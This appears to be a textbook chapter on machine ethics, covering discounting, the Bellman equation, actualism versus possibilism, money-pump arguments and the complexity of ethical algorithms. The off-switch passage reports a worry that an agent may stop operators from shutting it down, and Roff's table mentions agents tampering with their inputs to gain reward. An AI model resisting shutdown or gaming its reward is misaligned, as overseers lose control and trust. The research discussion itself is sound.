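| Never do anything dangerous | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Never annoy anyone | Satisfied | Violated |
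| Reach the destination | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Reach it without delay | Violated | Satisfied |

The first formula is the robot's top value and the second is its next. The last two are its "desires", whose rank depends on a number called the degree of morality. At degree 3 they rank below both values, so the robot asks. At degree 2, which might suit an urgent delivery to a surgeon, they rank above the value of not annoying anyone, so it uses the horn. Near the theatre the horn violates the top value, so the robot asks at both degrees 2 and 3. At degree 1 its desires would outrank safety, so Grandi and colleagues advise against allowing it.

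The method makes explanations short, because whenever it ranks one plan above another, a single level of values decides the ranking. As Grandi and colleagues acknowledge, it is weaker at handling values that a plan can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. Once the robot has sounded its horn, it has violated "never annoy anyone" for the whole history, and forty more blasts don't count as a worse violation. A designer could add separate values for at most one blast, at most two and so on, and count how many the plan satisfies, but this amounts to keeping a running sum.

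### The discounted return and the Bellman equation

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual measure of a policy's success is the discounted return. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards from now on, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

At γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, as in the step-by-step rule that failed with the hoist. In that example, tidying the cupboard has a return of 1 and mending the hoist has a return of −2 + 10γ, so mending has the higher return only if γ is greater than 0.3. Its return is 7 at γ = 0.9 but 0 at γ = 0.2.

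Every term after the first contains γ, so we can take it outside a bracket:

R = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + γ²r₄ + …) = r₁ + γR′

Here R′ is the return from the next step onwards. This small piece of algebra is what lets a program evaluate long sequences without listing them. Let W(s) be the highest expected return available from state s. Whatever the robot does first, the best it can do afterwards is W of the state it lands in, and nothing it does later can change the first reward. Averaging over the states it might land in gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

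W(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γW(s′)], summed over every s′ in S

The earlier formula for act utilitarianism in an MDP included a term for the baseline utility of the state reached. The Bellman equation sets that term to the discounted value of the best possible future. An agent that knows W can then choose one action at a time and still account for later consequences.

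For the hoist, we can solve the equation by working backwards. W is 0 when the work is finished and 10 when the hoist is in pieces. At the start, W is the larger of 1 and −2 + 10γ.

If the robot can return to a state it has already visited, W depends on itself and there is no last step to work back from. The program can instead start with any guess for W in each state, then repeatedly substitute its guesses into the right-hand side of the equation to get new ones. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, an error of 100 shrinks to about 0.5 or less after 50 rounds. This also proves that the equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, because a round would bring two different solutions closer together, yet it must leave every solution unchanged.

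The derivation assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to later rewards. A reward for annoying at most one person breaks this assumption, because it depends on what happened earlier. As with the painful physiotherapy, the designer has to include the relevant history in the state.

### Is discounting a moral claim?

Taken literally, a discount factor makes a harm matter less because it comes later. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a step lasts a day. After 365 steps the weight is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, so the robot would accept 39 deaths a year from now to prevent one today, even though the engineer who chose 0.99 probably had no view about that trade-off.

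Bentham counted how soon a pleasure will come as part of its value. Henry Sidgwick disagreed, and held that from an impartial standpoint the date of an experience matters only because later experiences are less certain. Sidgwick's view is much easier to defend, because pain that is a year away when the robot makes its decision will feel just as bad to the patient as the same pain would now.

Engineers also discount rewards to keep the return finite when the rewards never end. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Discounting can also create a best option where there was none. Without it, the robot with the maturing cheese could always do better by waiting another day. If the cheese is worth n on day n and the robot multiplies its value by 0.9ⁿ, days 9 and 10 tie for best.

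A second reason is that the process may stop. If there is a chance of 1 − γ at each step that no more rewards will come, the expected undiscounted total is exactly the discounted return. The threshold for the hoist then means that the repair is worth starting if the second hour has more than a 30% chance of happening. On this reading, γ is a forecast and has nothing to do with caring less about the future. (Whether the robot itself will carry out its later steps is a separate problem.)

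But forecasts belong in the transition probabilities, where they can differ from one outcome to another. A single γ discounts everything that happens next year by the same factor. The robot may well have broken down by then, which is a good reason to discount the cupboards it would have tidied, but not the injuries from a hoist it assembled badly, because the residents will still be there.

A designer can keep the technical benefits of discounting without accepting the moral claim by applying Railton's distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure. The program can use γ = 0.99 to find several candidate policies, and the designer can then compare them by their undiscounted totals over the robot's working life and its aftermath. If a higher discount factor leads to a better policy by that test, the designer should use it.

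### Sequences that never end

The undiscounted sum can fail to rank sequences of actions that have no end. Receiving 1 at every step and receiving 2 at every step both add up to infinity, although the second is better. Alternating between 1 and −1 gives running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which never settle on a value.

One remedy is to maximise the average reward per step in the long run. This correctly ranks the endless 2s higher, and it suits a lift controller, where the first few minutes hardly matter. But it is a very bad ethical rule, because a thousand years of disaster followed by endless 1s has the same long-run average as endless 1s from the start.

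Overtaking compares running totals instead. One sequence outranks another if its total is higher at every step from some point onwards. This rule ranks the endless 2s higher, and it also ranks the thousand years of disaster lower, because the loss is never made up in the running total. A weaker version, called catching up, counts a sequence as at least as good as another if its total is never lower from some point onwards.

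Suppose a robot must water a garden every other day forever, and each watering is worth 1. It can start today (1, 0, 1, 0, …) or tomorrow (0, 1, 0, 1, …). The running total for starting today is 1 ahead after the first day, level after the second, and so on.

| Rule | Start today | Start tomorrow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Infinite | Infinite | None |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | Today |
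| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Overtaking | Ahead at odd steps only | Never ahead | Unranked |
| Catching up | Never behind | Behind at odd steps | Today |

Even with a distant cut-off date, the ranking depends on whether the date falls on an odd or even step. Starting today comes out ahead by 1 if the step is odd, and the options tie if it is even.

We can't consistently hold that adding an empty day at the start never matters, that losing a watering always makes a schedule worse, and that "equally good" carries over from one pair of schedules to the next. The second schedule is the first with an empty day added at the start, so if empty days there never matter, the two are equally good. Adding another empty day gives a third schedule, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which must then be as good as the second, and therefore as good as the first. But the third schedule is the first without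 its first watering, so it is worse.

Under average reward, the second claim fails and all three schedules are equal. Under discounting and catching up, the first claim fails. The first claim also fails under overtaking, which only ranks today's start above the third schedule and leaves tomorrow's start unranked against both. Today's and tomorrow's starts are then both maximal and neither is optimal, which seems about right for a garden.

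### Does reward-seeking make an agent a utilitarian?

Reinforcement learning is based on these equations. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that reinforcement learning "smuggles in" a moral theory, hedonistic act utilitarianism. The program Jeremy was built to follow this theory. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) warns that the theory could justify humiliating one group for everyone else's enjoyment.

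Roff bases her argument on a likeness of structure. A utilitarian can't define the good in terms of itself, so she uses pleasure and pain as signals of it. The learner uses reward in the same way, and estimates the value of a state from the rewards it expects to follow. Both take the standard of success as something outside their control, and both maximise. Roff concludes that familiar objections to utilitarianism should predict how such programs go wrong, and she offers several matches:

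| Objection to utilitarianism | Problem in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Pursuing the greatest good can override people's rights | An agent with one objective ignores its side effects |
| Bentham ranked a trivial game as high as poetry if it gave equal pleasure | An agent earns reward in a way its designer didn't intend |
| Robert Nozick's "experience machine" would supply endless pleasant illusions | An agent tampers with its own inputs to get more reward |

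A reward, however, is only a number, and a designer can attach it to anything. A program could receive 1 for each goat in Texas, with no pleasure involved. It could also receive −1,000 for telling a lie, whatever the lie leads to, because the reward in an MDP can depend on the action as well as the state. Roff anticipates part of this objection and answers that the mathematical idea of utility developed from the moral one, through Bentham, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Bellman. But that history doesn't determine what a particular program is rewarded for.

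The word "hedonistic" is the weakest part of Roff's claim. It would require reward to be the agent's pleasure, which is a separate and difficult question. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015), which calls its theory "very preliminary", defines happiness as how much better things turn out than the agent expected, so an agent that receives a large reward exactly as predicted is not happy. If reward were the agent's pleasure, an agent that maximised it would be an egoist, not a utilitarian. Roff herself says that utilitarianism is not egoism, yet in her example a utilitarian choosing between three actions picks the one that gives the utilitarian herself the most pleasure.

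Her argument is stronger without the hedonism. Whatever the rewards stand for, the standard method adds them up over time and looks for the highest total, so a large enough gain can outweigh any loss elsewhere. If it discounts the future only slightly, the agent with the −1,000 penalty will tell one lie now to avoid telling two later. Similarly, a robot with a heavy penalty for pushing people would push one person to prevent five pushes. To forbid lying outright, the designer would have to remove it from the list of actions.

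Roff argues that giving the agent several objectives doesn't solve this problem, because the agent still needs a way to settle conflicts between them, and averaging them or ranking them in a fixed order may be arbitrary. She suggests adding constraints, or a further value such as fairness to settle these conflicts. She also suggests borrowing the idea of moderation from virtue ethics, so that an agent could recognize when it has had enough reward.

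Getting an agent to stop once it has done enough is harder than it sounds. Suppose a designer caps the care-home robot's total reward at 100, hoping that it will stop there. If the robot calculates a 99% probability that it has reached the cap, checking its work again has a small positive expected value, and so does each further check. It will keep checking forever unless each check carries a penalty or the designer gives it a stopping rule that doesn't maximise anything.

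## Choosing a step and choosing a whole plan

Taking the bath hoist apart is worthwhile only if the robot puts it back together. If the robot turns to something else after the first hour, the plan is worth −2, and the robot should have tidied the cupboard instead. A designer can treat a power cut in the second hour as chance and give it a probability. It is less obvious how to treat a robot that could finish the job but won't.

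Philosophers discuss the human version of this problem through Professor Procrastinate, a character best known from Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*. An editor asks him to review a book, and he is the best person to do it. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off, and nobody will review the book. If he declines, a less suitable reviewer will do it. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

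| What he does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines | 2 |
| Accepts and doesn't write it | −5 |

Nothing would prevent him from writing the review, but he wouldn't write it. Should he accept?

### What he could do and what he would do

Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists think he should decline, because they compare what would in fact happen after each answer, and accepting would lead to −5 while declining would lead to 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that the two sides can agree about everything he is able to do but disagree about which of those things count as options when we work out his obligations.

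A program can be possibilist without its designer having thought about the question. The Bellman equation values a state by the best action available there, which assumes that the agent will take that action. To make the program actualist, the designer would replace the best action with a forecast of what the agent will do. If the professor has a probability p of writing the review, accepting is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5. This is more than 2 if p is above 7/15, or about 47%.

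The main objection to possibilism is that following it can bring about the worst outcome. Possibilists must say that the professor ought to accept the review, however terrible the results of not writing it would be and however certain it is that he won't write it. They reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline if he isn't going to write. This is coherent, but a machine that has to answer the editor now can act on only one of these obligations.

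Actualism has the opposite fault of excusing people because of their own bad character. Suppose a murderer will choose to kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one person today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day.

Actualism can also give the professor two obligations that he can't fulfil together. He ought to decline, because 2 is more than −5. But if we compare whole sequences, he ought to accept and write, because 10 is more than 2. Jackson and Pargetter deny that this refutes the view. They argue that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write. If he did accept and write, he would have had no obligation to decline, so he can do everything he ought to do. This is still a problem for a programmer, because the professor has to give the editor one answer and this version of actualism doesn't settle which obligation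 comes first.

Douglas Portmore's securitism lies between the two views. Roughly, a course of action counts as an option only if the agent can secure it now. The agent secures it by forming an intention that would lead to it, while having only attitudes that the facts support. The professor ought to accept if deciding today to write the review would get it written, even if he was about to accept with no intention of writing it. He ought to decline if no decision he could make today would get it written.

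Jacob Ross gives a case that makes securitism look unstable. Sally has an excellent character, but kidnappers are going to corrupt her. In five years she will still be able to refrain from killing anyone, but no intention she forms today would make her do so. The best she can secure today is that she will kill one person then instead of two. On Portmore's view, as of today she ought to kill one person in five years, but when the time comes she ought to kill nobody. A securitist can answer that Sally should treat choices she can't yet control like other people's choices, which she can only predict. That seems right as advice about what to prepare for, but it is an odd account of what she ought to do.

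In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman defend a hybrid view. It includes what Timmerman calls a practical "ought", which takes the agent's shortcomings into account and may recommend a wrong act now to prevent a worse one later. This fits a division of labour in which the designer judges the robot by the best it could have done, while the robot chooses using a forecast of its own behaviour.

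### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists face a similar problem with agents whose later preferences conflict with their earlier plans. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, compares three principles for such agents:

- A naive agent picks the plan with the best result and starts on it, without asking whether it will stick to the plan. It picks again in the same way at each later choice.
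- A sophisticated agent works backwards from the end. It predicts what it would choose at each later point and picks the best plan that it would actually carry out.
- A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would by then prefer to do something else. Edward McClennen introduced this principle in 1990.

Suppose the professor wants today to write the review, but will prefer to watch television when the evening comes. By today's values, the principles lead to these results:

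| Principle | Today | In the evening | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accepts | Watches television | −5 |
| Sophisticated | Declines | Watches television | 2 |
| Resolute | Accepts | Writes the review | 10 |

Resolute choice gives the best result if the professor is capable of it. A person would need willpower, but a programmer could store the plan and stop the robot from choosing again. Petersen notes that AI alignment researchers call an informal version of this idea "updatelessness". The stored plan can contain a response to every event the programmer foresaw, but a robot that can't choose again will handle unforeseen events badly.

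### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond argued that an agent who cares only about consequences, and chooses consistently as it moves through a plan, must maximise expected utility. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, represents decisions as trees. Some branch points are choices, others are chance events, and each path ends in a consequence. His argument has four main premises:

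1. The agent has at least one acceptable choice at every choice point in every finite tree.
2. Which choices are acceptable at a point depends only on the part of the tree that still lies ahead.
3. The consequences that the agent's choices may lead to depend only on which consequences, with which probabilities, the tree makes available. The order of the choices makes no difference.
4. The agent's ranking of gambles is continuous, so it has no sudden jumps as probabilities change.

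Hammond calls the third premise consequentialism. Together, the three premises imply that the agent's choices follow a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies the independence axiom. If continuity is also assumed, the ranking is by expected utility.

Allais's lottery with 100 tickets shows how independence follows from the premises. In one tree, tickets 1 to 89 save 100 people, and in another they save nobody. If the agent chooses between the safe option and the gamble only after the draw has ruled out those tickets, it faces the same choice in both trees, so by premise 2 it must choose the same way in both. By premise 3, it must also choose that way before the draw, because choosing earlier doesn't change the overall chances. People who play safe in the first tree and gamble in the second therefore violate at least one of the premises.

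They can reply that the past matters. In the first tree, 100 people were certain to live unless the agent gambled. In the second, they would have died anyway in most of the possible draws. The agent may think it owes more caution to people who were safe at the start, which means rejecting premise 2. Epstein and Segal's program also violates that premise when it takes into account what the loser of a fair coin toss could have won.

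A supporter of Hammond can try to keep the premise by including the past in the consequences. "Nobody saved, although 100 were safe at the start" then counts as a different outcome from "nobody saved". But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that if we can divide outcomes as finely as we like, any sequence of choices becomes compatible with the requirements of rationality. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. A designer who adopts this rule still has to decide, without help from Hammond's argument, whether it is rational to care about a broken promise or an unfair draw.

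In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond says that his earlier work couldn't deal satisfactorily with events of probability zero. He extends the theory with infinitely small probabilities, which leads to a lexicographic form of expected utility. He later returned to the subject in terms of regret, as the title of *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) indicates.

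### How harmless swaps can leave an agent worse off

Hammond's conclusion rules out the incomplete rankings that maximal choice was meant to handle. The care home's night routines illustrate the problem. Routine A scores 5 for privacy and 1 for safety, while B scores 3 for privacy and 4 for safety. A− is the same as A except that it scores only 4 for privacy. A outranks A−, but neither is comparable with B.

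The robot is running A when the manufacturer offers to replace it with B. Neither routine outranks the other, so the robot may accept. The manufacturer then offers to replace B with A−. Again, neither outranks the other, so the robot may accept. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with A−, although it could have kept A.

Premises 2 and 3 conflict for an agent that has this ranking and picks any maximal option. At the second offer, only B and A− remain, so by premise 2 the robot may choose either. But it would never choose A− if it could pick from all three routines at once, so by premise 3 its choices must never lead to A−.

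A money pump is a series of offers that gets an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's first example is a professor with circular preferences, who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. He holds A, and a dean charges him $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He ends up with A again but has paid $60.

Foresight defeats this scheme, because a professor who sees the third swap coming will stop at C. It doesn't defeat a version in which the dean asks for the fee first:

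1. Pay a small fee to keep A and end the conversation, or hear the next offer.
2. Take B, or hear the last offer.
3. Take C, or keep A for free.

At the last offer, the professor would take C. Knowing this, he would take B at the second offer. His first choice is therefore between B and A minus the fee, and he prefers A by enough to pay the fee. He pays to keep a contract that he could have kept by refusing every offer.

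The robot with routines A, B and A− is better off than the professor, because nothing forces it to accept either offer. But Gustafsson constructs a sequence that forces an agent with an incomplete ranking to lose. He first argues for a principle of precaution, under which the agent should avoid a later choice if that choice might leave it with something worse than what it can have now and can't leave it with anything better.

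This principle protects the robot from the two swaps by making it keep A. To build the new sequence, let A−− be another version of A, with 3.5 for privacy, and let B− be a version of B with 3 for safety. The manufacturer makes up to four offers:

| Offer | If the robot accepts | If the robot refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets A− | It hears offer 2 |
| 2 | It gets A−− | It hears offer 3 |
| 3 | It gets B | It hears offer 4 |
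| 4 | It gets B− | It keeps A |

The robot reasons backwards from offer 4, where A and B− are incomparable, so it might choose either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't leave it with anything better than B, so it would accept B. At offer 2, it might take A−− or go on to get B, because these are also incomparable. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and couldn't leave it with anything better than A−. So the robot accepts A− at once and loses a unit of privacy, although it could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

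The argument is weakest where the robot gives up privacy as a precaution against its own later choices, because it could simply decide now to refuse everything. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the related objection that an agent could avoid the loss by looking at the full tree. Gustafsson's defence relies on a principle very like Hammond's second premise. He thinks the routines the robot has turned down should not influence its choice at offer 4, because they are no longer available.

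Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. He also distinguishes the claim that rationality requires a complete ranking from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have one. Even a successful argument for the first claim wouldn't show how a particular program will behave.

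### Rules that leave the ranking incomplete

The simplest protection is for the robot to remember which options it has turned down and never accept anything worse than one of them. If it swaps A for B, it will then refuse A−. In the sequence of four offers, a robot that has refused B won't take B−, so it knows that it will keep A if it reaches the last offer. It therefore has no reason to pay in advance.

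Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), applies a similar idea to whole plans. At each choice, the agent does the following:

1. Among the plans still available, it drops any that another outranks, and then any that are exactly as good as one it has dropped.
2. Among the rest, it drops any plan that another plan outranked earlier.
3. It picks any plan that remains.

After swapping A for B, the robot finds that neither B nor A− outranks the other. But A outranked A− at the start, so the robot drops A− and keeps B. It could equally have kept A throughout. The second step is used only to choose between plans when the ranking doesn't settle the choice, so DSM never makes the agent choose something it ranks lower, whereas resolute choice may.

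Petersen proves that when outcomes are certain, a naive agent using DSM never ends up with an outcome worse than one another available plan would have produced. He extends the proof to uncertain outcomes, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A sophisticated agent using DSM doesn't need that condition. When its ranking leaves a later choice open, it solves the problem once for each option it might choose there, then compares the solutions.

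Gustafsson would object that DSM lets a sunk cost influence the second choice, when A is no longer available. This objection is strong against an agent that gives up something better because of its past, but much weaker against DSM, since the robot has no reason to prefer A− to B and loses nothing by using its record to decide.

Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, a view that Wentworth had earlier rejected. We can see the attraction of their argument by adding a coin toss. Suppose the manufacturer will offer one of two changes to the night routine:

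| Coin | Change in privacy | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | −1 | +5 |
| Tails | +5 | −1 |

The ranking permits the robot to refuse either change when it comes up. But a robot that refuses both gains nothing, while one that accepts both gains an average of 2 units on each value, so before the toss the robot should want to commit to accepting both. It would then act like an agent that values a unit of safety at somewhere between 0.2 and 5 units of privacy. Wentworth and Lorell think that a system able to modify itself in this way would lose the more serious kind of incompleteness.

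In a discussion of his post, Petersen answers that his results rule out any alternative that would predictably be better by the agent's own ranking. In the coin example, this seems to depend on the robot keeping the plan it made before the toss. Refusing on heads and accepting on tails is a permissible plan, because it gains an average of 2.5 units of privacy and loses only 0.5 units of safety. Accepting on heads and refusing on tails is permissible for the same reason. If the robot chooses a new plan after the toss, it can refuse on heads under the first plan and on tails under the second, and so gain nothing in either case.

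### Replanning, updates and the off switch

A programmer can remove the professor's problem by fixing every later choice in advance. If the robot's policy includes finishing the hoist and nobody changes the policy, what the robot could do is the same as what it would do. The programmer can then compare whole policies and install the best one.

Many programs replan as they go, which brings the problem back unless DSM also has a record of which plans were outranked earlier. If a restart erases the record after the robot has swapped A for B, the robot will again treat A− as acceptable. The designer therefore has to protect the record as carefully as the ranking.

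If the robot expects a software update, it is in Sally's position. Its present program can't secure what the updated one will do, so the robot should predict the new program's choices as it would another agent's. If the update will probably stop it from reassembling hoists, the robot should leave the hoist alone today, even if the present program would have finished the job.

New options can also change the robot's behaviour in ways its first plan didn't cover. Some researchers worry that an agent using DSM will gradually come to act as if its ranking were complete, an effect Petersen calls trammelling. He argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows all the possibilities from the start. When options appear that it hadn't thought of, some trammelling can occur, but he proves that it can never exceed a limit set by the number of mutually incomparable options.

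The worry matters because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to design an agent that lets people switch it off. The agent would have no preference between courses of events that differ in when it shuts down, so it would have no reason to press its off switch or to stop anyone else from pressing it. A critic in the discussion of Petersen's post objects that DSM only moves the trammelling to the start, when the agent is turned on and picks a plan. If that plan requires the switch to stay unpressed, the agent may stop its operators from pressing it.

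Petersen replies that one choice doesn't reveal a complete ranking. An agent that picked B from A, B and an improved version of A might pick the improved A if offered the same choice again. He is right about the ranking, but the operators have to deal with the plan the agent actually picked. Petersen agrees that having several permissible plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to switch off, and says Thornley's proposal adds further requirements on how the agent chooses between them.

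## What it costs to find the best sequence

The care-home robot had only two plans to compare, mending the hoist and tidying the cupboard. If it had twenty possible jobs and could do any number of them in any order, it would have more than six quintillion plans. A rule that ranks plans is of little use if the robot can't evaluate them all before it has to act.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) asks which moral rules a machine could follow in a reasonable time. He uses computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

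### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Complexity theory counts steps instead of seconds, because the time each step takes depends on the computer. It measures how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. A method takes polynomial time if it never needs more than about nᶜ steps, for some fixed c. For n = 60, n² is 3,600, while 2ⁿ is over a quintillion. At a billion steps a second, n² steps take a few millionths of a second and 2ⁿ steps take about 37 years. Adding one to n doubles 2ⁿ, so a computer a thousand times faster could increase n by only about ten in the same time.

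Four classes of yes-or-no problems matter here.

| Class | What puts a problem in it |
|---|---|
| P | A program can find the answer in polynomial time |
| NP | When the answer is yes, there is a proof that a program can check in polynomial time |
| co-NP | When the answer is no, there is a proof that a program can check in polynomial time |
| PSPACE | A program can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

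Finding a rota that satisfies every nurse's requests may take a long search, but checking a proposed rota is quick, so the question "Is there such a rota?" is in NP. The question "Does every possible rota fail?" is in co-NP, because a single rota that works proves the answer is no.

A problem is hard for a class if a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time method, though nobody has proved it. PSPACE contains the other three classes, and its complete problems would probably have no polynomial-time method even if the NP-complete ones did.

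### From one action to many

Stenseke starts with the easiest case, in which the agent will perform only one action and has an oracle, an imaginary device that gives the value of any option in a single step. The agent queries the oracle about each of n actions and keeps track of the best so far, which takes n evaluations. If it has to query separately for i different values, such as pleasure and fairness, it needs n × i evaluations, which is still polynomial.

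Finding the best option becomes difficult when the agent can combine actions. With n actions available, the agent can choose at least one in 2ⁿ − 1 ways. If order matters, the number of plans is roughly 2.7 times n! (the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n).

| Possible actions | One action | Any set of actions | Any set, in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
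| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 quintillion |

At a billion evaluations a second, checking every plan counted in the last entry would take about 210 years. These figures exclude plans that repeat an action, and including those would add many more.

The agent can't safely skip any combination of actions, because Stenseke allows a combination to have any value, regardless of the values of its parts. For example, lifting one end of a stretcher is harmful, but lifting both ends saves the patient. If values added up, the agent could evaluate each action once and perform all those with positive values. The exponential growth in computation therefore comes from interactions between actions, and a problem with few interactions can require much less computation.

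Because the best way to continue depends only on the present state, the Bellman equation needs a value for each state instead of each sequence. But the number of states can also grow very quickly. If 30 true-or-false facts describe the care home, there are 2³⁰ possible states, or just over a billion, and the standard method goes through all of them in every round.

### Doing without the oracle

Real agents have no oracle, so they must work out what their actions will lead to. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each variable to its direct causes and gives the variable's probability for each combination of those causes. Stenseke draws one for a trolley problem. In it, a public holiday and rain affect the station staff, whose stress can lead to a runaway trolley.

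The time needed to calculate a probability depends heavily on the network's shape. If 20 true-or-false variables form a chain, each depending only on the one before, a program can calculate the probability of the last in about 80 steps, while listing every combination of their values would take over a million. But with no restriction on the network's shape, calculating an exact probability is NP-hard, and so is approximating it to a guaranteed accuracy.

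Approximation becomes tractable if the network contains no extreme probabilities, such as values near 0. A medical robot's network violates this condition if it includes a drug with a one-in-a-million chance of killing the patient, and such rare disasters are among the outcomes a designer most wants the robot to predict.

Hidden facts make planning harder still. A robot that hears a thud behind a closed door can't tell whether a resident or a book has fallen. In a partly observed Markov decision process, the agent chooses each action based on what it has observed so far. If it makes one of two observations at each step, there are over a million possible sequences of observations after 20 steps, and the best action may differ for each. Finding the best policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, which means no program can solve every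 case correctly, however long it runs.

Stenseke also describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. While a babysitter attends to one child, the others keep getting into mischief, so what the staff know about them goes out of date. Finding the best way to allocate attention in such problems is PSPACE-hard, and so is even determining whether the best possible reward is above zero. This second result rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to come close to the best reward.

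### Checking one plan against all the others

A utilitarian agent can't avoid the search by getting a plan from somewhere else and checking that it is permissible. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan against the utilitarian rule is PSPACE-complete. The agent knows exactly what the plan will do, but it must also establish that no other plan ends in a better state.

Their proof turns any planning task into a question about permissibility. Suppose we want to know whether a robot can shift the boxes in a crowded storeroom until it reaches a wheelchair at the back. We extend the task as follows:

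1. Add two facts, g₁ and g₂, both false at the start.
2. Add an action a₁ that is always available and makes g₁ true, such as ringing a bell.
3. Add an action a₂ that makes g₂ true but is available only when the robot has reached the wheelchair.
4. Make g₁ the new goal. Give g₁ and g₂ a utility of 1 each, and everything else 0.

The plan "ring the bell" ends in a state worth 1. The only better states are worth 2, and the robot can reach one only by getting to the wheelchair. So ringing the bell is permissible exactly when the storeroom puzzle has no solution. The translation adds only two facts and two actions, so a quick test of permissibility would also quickly determine whether any planning task has a solution. That problem was already known to be PSPACE-complete.

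The problem doesn't seem to belong in NP, because the better plan may be too long to check quickly. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, 20 discs take over a million moves. A program can still find the answer with little memory. To check whether one state can be reached from another in eight steps, it tries each possible halfway state and checks whether each half can be covered in four steps, splitting those halves in the same way. It saves memory by erasing each failed attempt before trying the next, but the search may take an astronomical amount of time.

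Lindner and colleagues get very different results for their other principles.

| Principle | What the program has to examine | Cost of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Each action in the plan | Linear time |
| Do no harm | Every way of skipping some of the plan's actions | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm, double effect | Every way of deleting harmful effects from the plan's actions | co-NP-complete |
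| Utilitarian, Asimovian | Everything the robot could have done instead | PSPACE-complete |

The deontological check tests each action in the plan for negative utility, so a plan twice as long takes twice as long to check. The do-no-harm check is harder because it covers every combination of skipped actions, and a plan with 20 actions has over a million such combinations.

The proof that there is no general shortcut uses 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Suppose a plan turns on a row of switches, then tests a list of requirements such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". If the switches meet every requirement, a safety device removes an existing harm, but the plan's last action brings the harm back. The plan breaks the do-no-harm principle if skipping the last action and leaving some switches off would meet every requirement. Finding out whether any setting of the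 switches meets every requirement is 3SAT.

The linear time for deontology is the time needed to check a given plan, and it doesn't include finding one. A robot that must reach the wheelchair without performing any bad action can exclude those actions, but it still has to solve the storeroom puzzle with the rest. Its only advantage over a utilitarian robot is that it can stop searching once it has found a plan.

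Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, contrast these results with C. J. Reynolds's 2005 finding that evaluating actions takes exponential time in the worst case under both consequentialism and deontology. The two sets of findings, which they call conflicting, can both be right if they concern different tasks. The check by Lindner and colleagues is fast because somebody has already rated every action as good, bad or neutral. A robot that must work out for itself whether a remark is a lie, or whether taking on a job will make it break a promise, has to predict what people will believe and what it will later be able to do. Those predictions can take as much computation under deontology as under utilitarianism.

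### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

Stenseke concludes from results like these that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He is right if a perfect machine must quickly find the best plan in every situation, however large, and if the usual beliefs about NP hold. But a machine that doesn't meet that standard could still do its job without ever making a mistake.

The results describe the worst case as problems grow, so they don't show that any particular problem is hard. Stenseke points out that with four actions, even the most thorough search needs only 64 evaluations. A dispensing machine that faces a few hundred situations could store the best response to each. Stenseke also notes that many NP-hard problems are manageable when one of their features stays small. Conversely, a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is too slow to be useful, even though it counts as polynomial.

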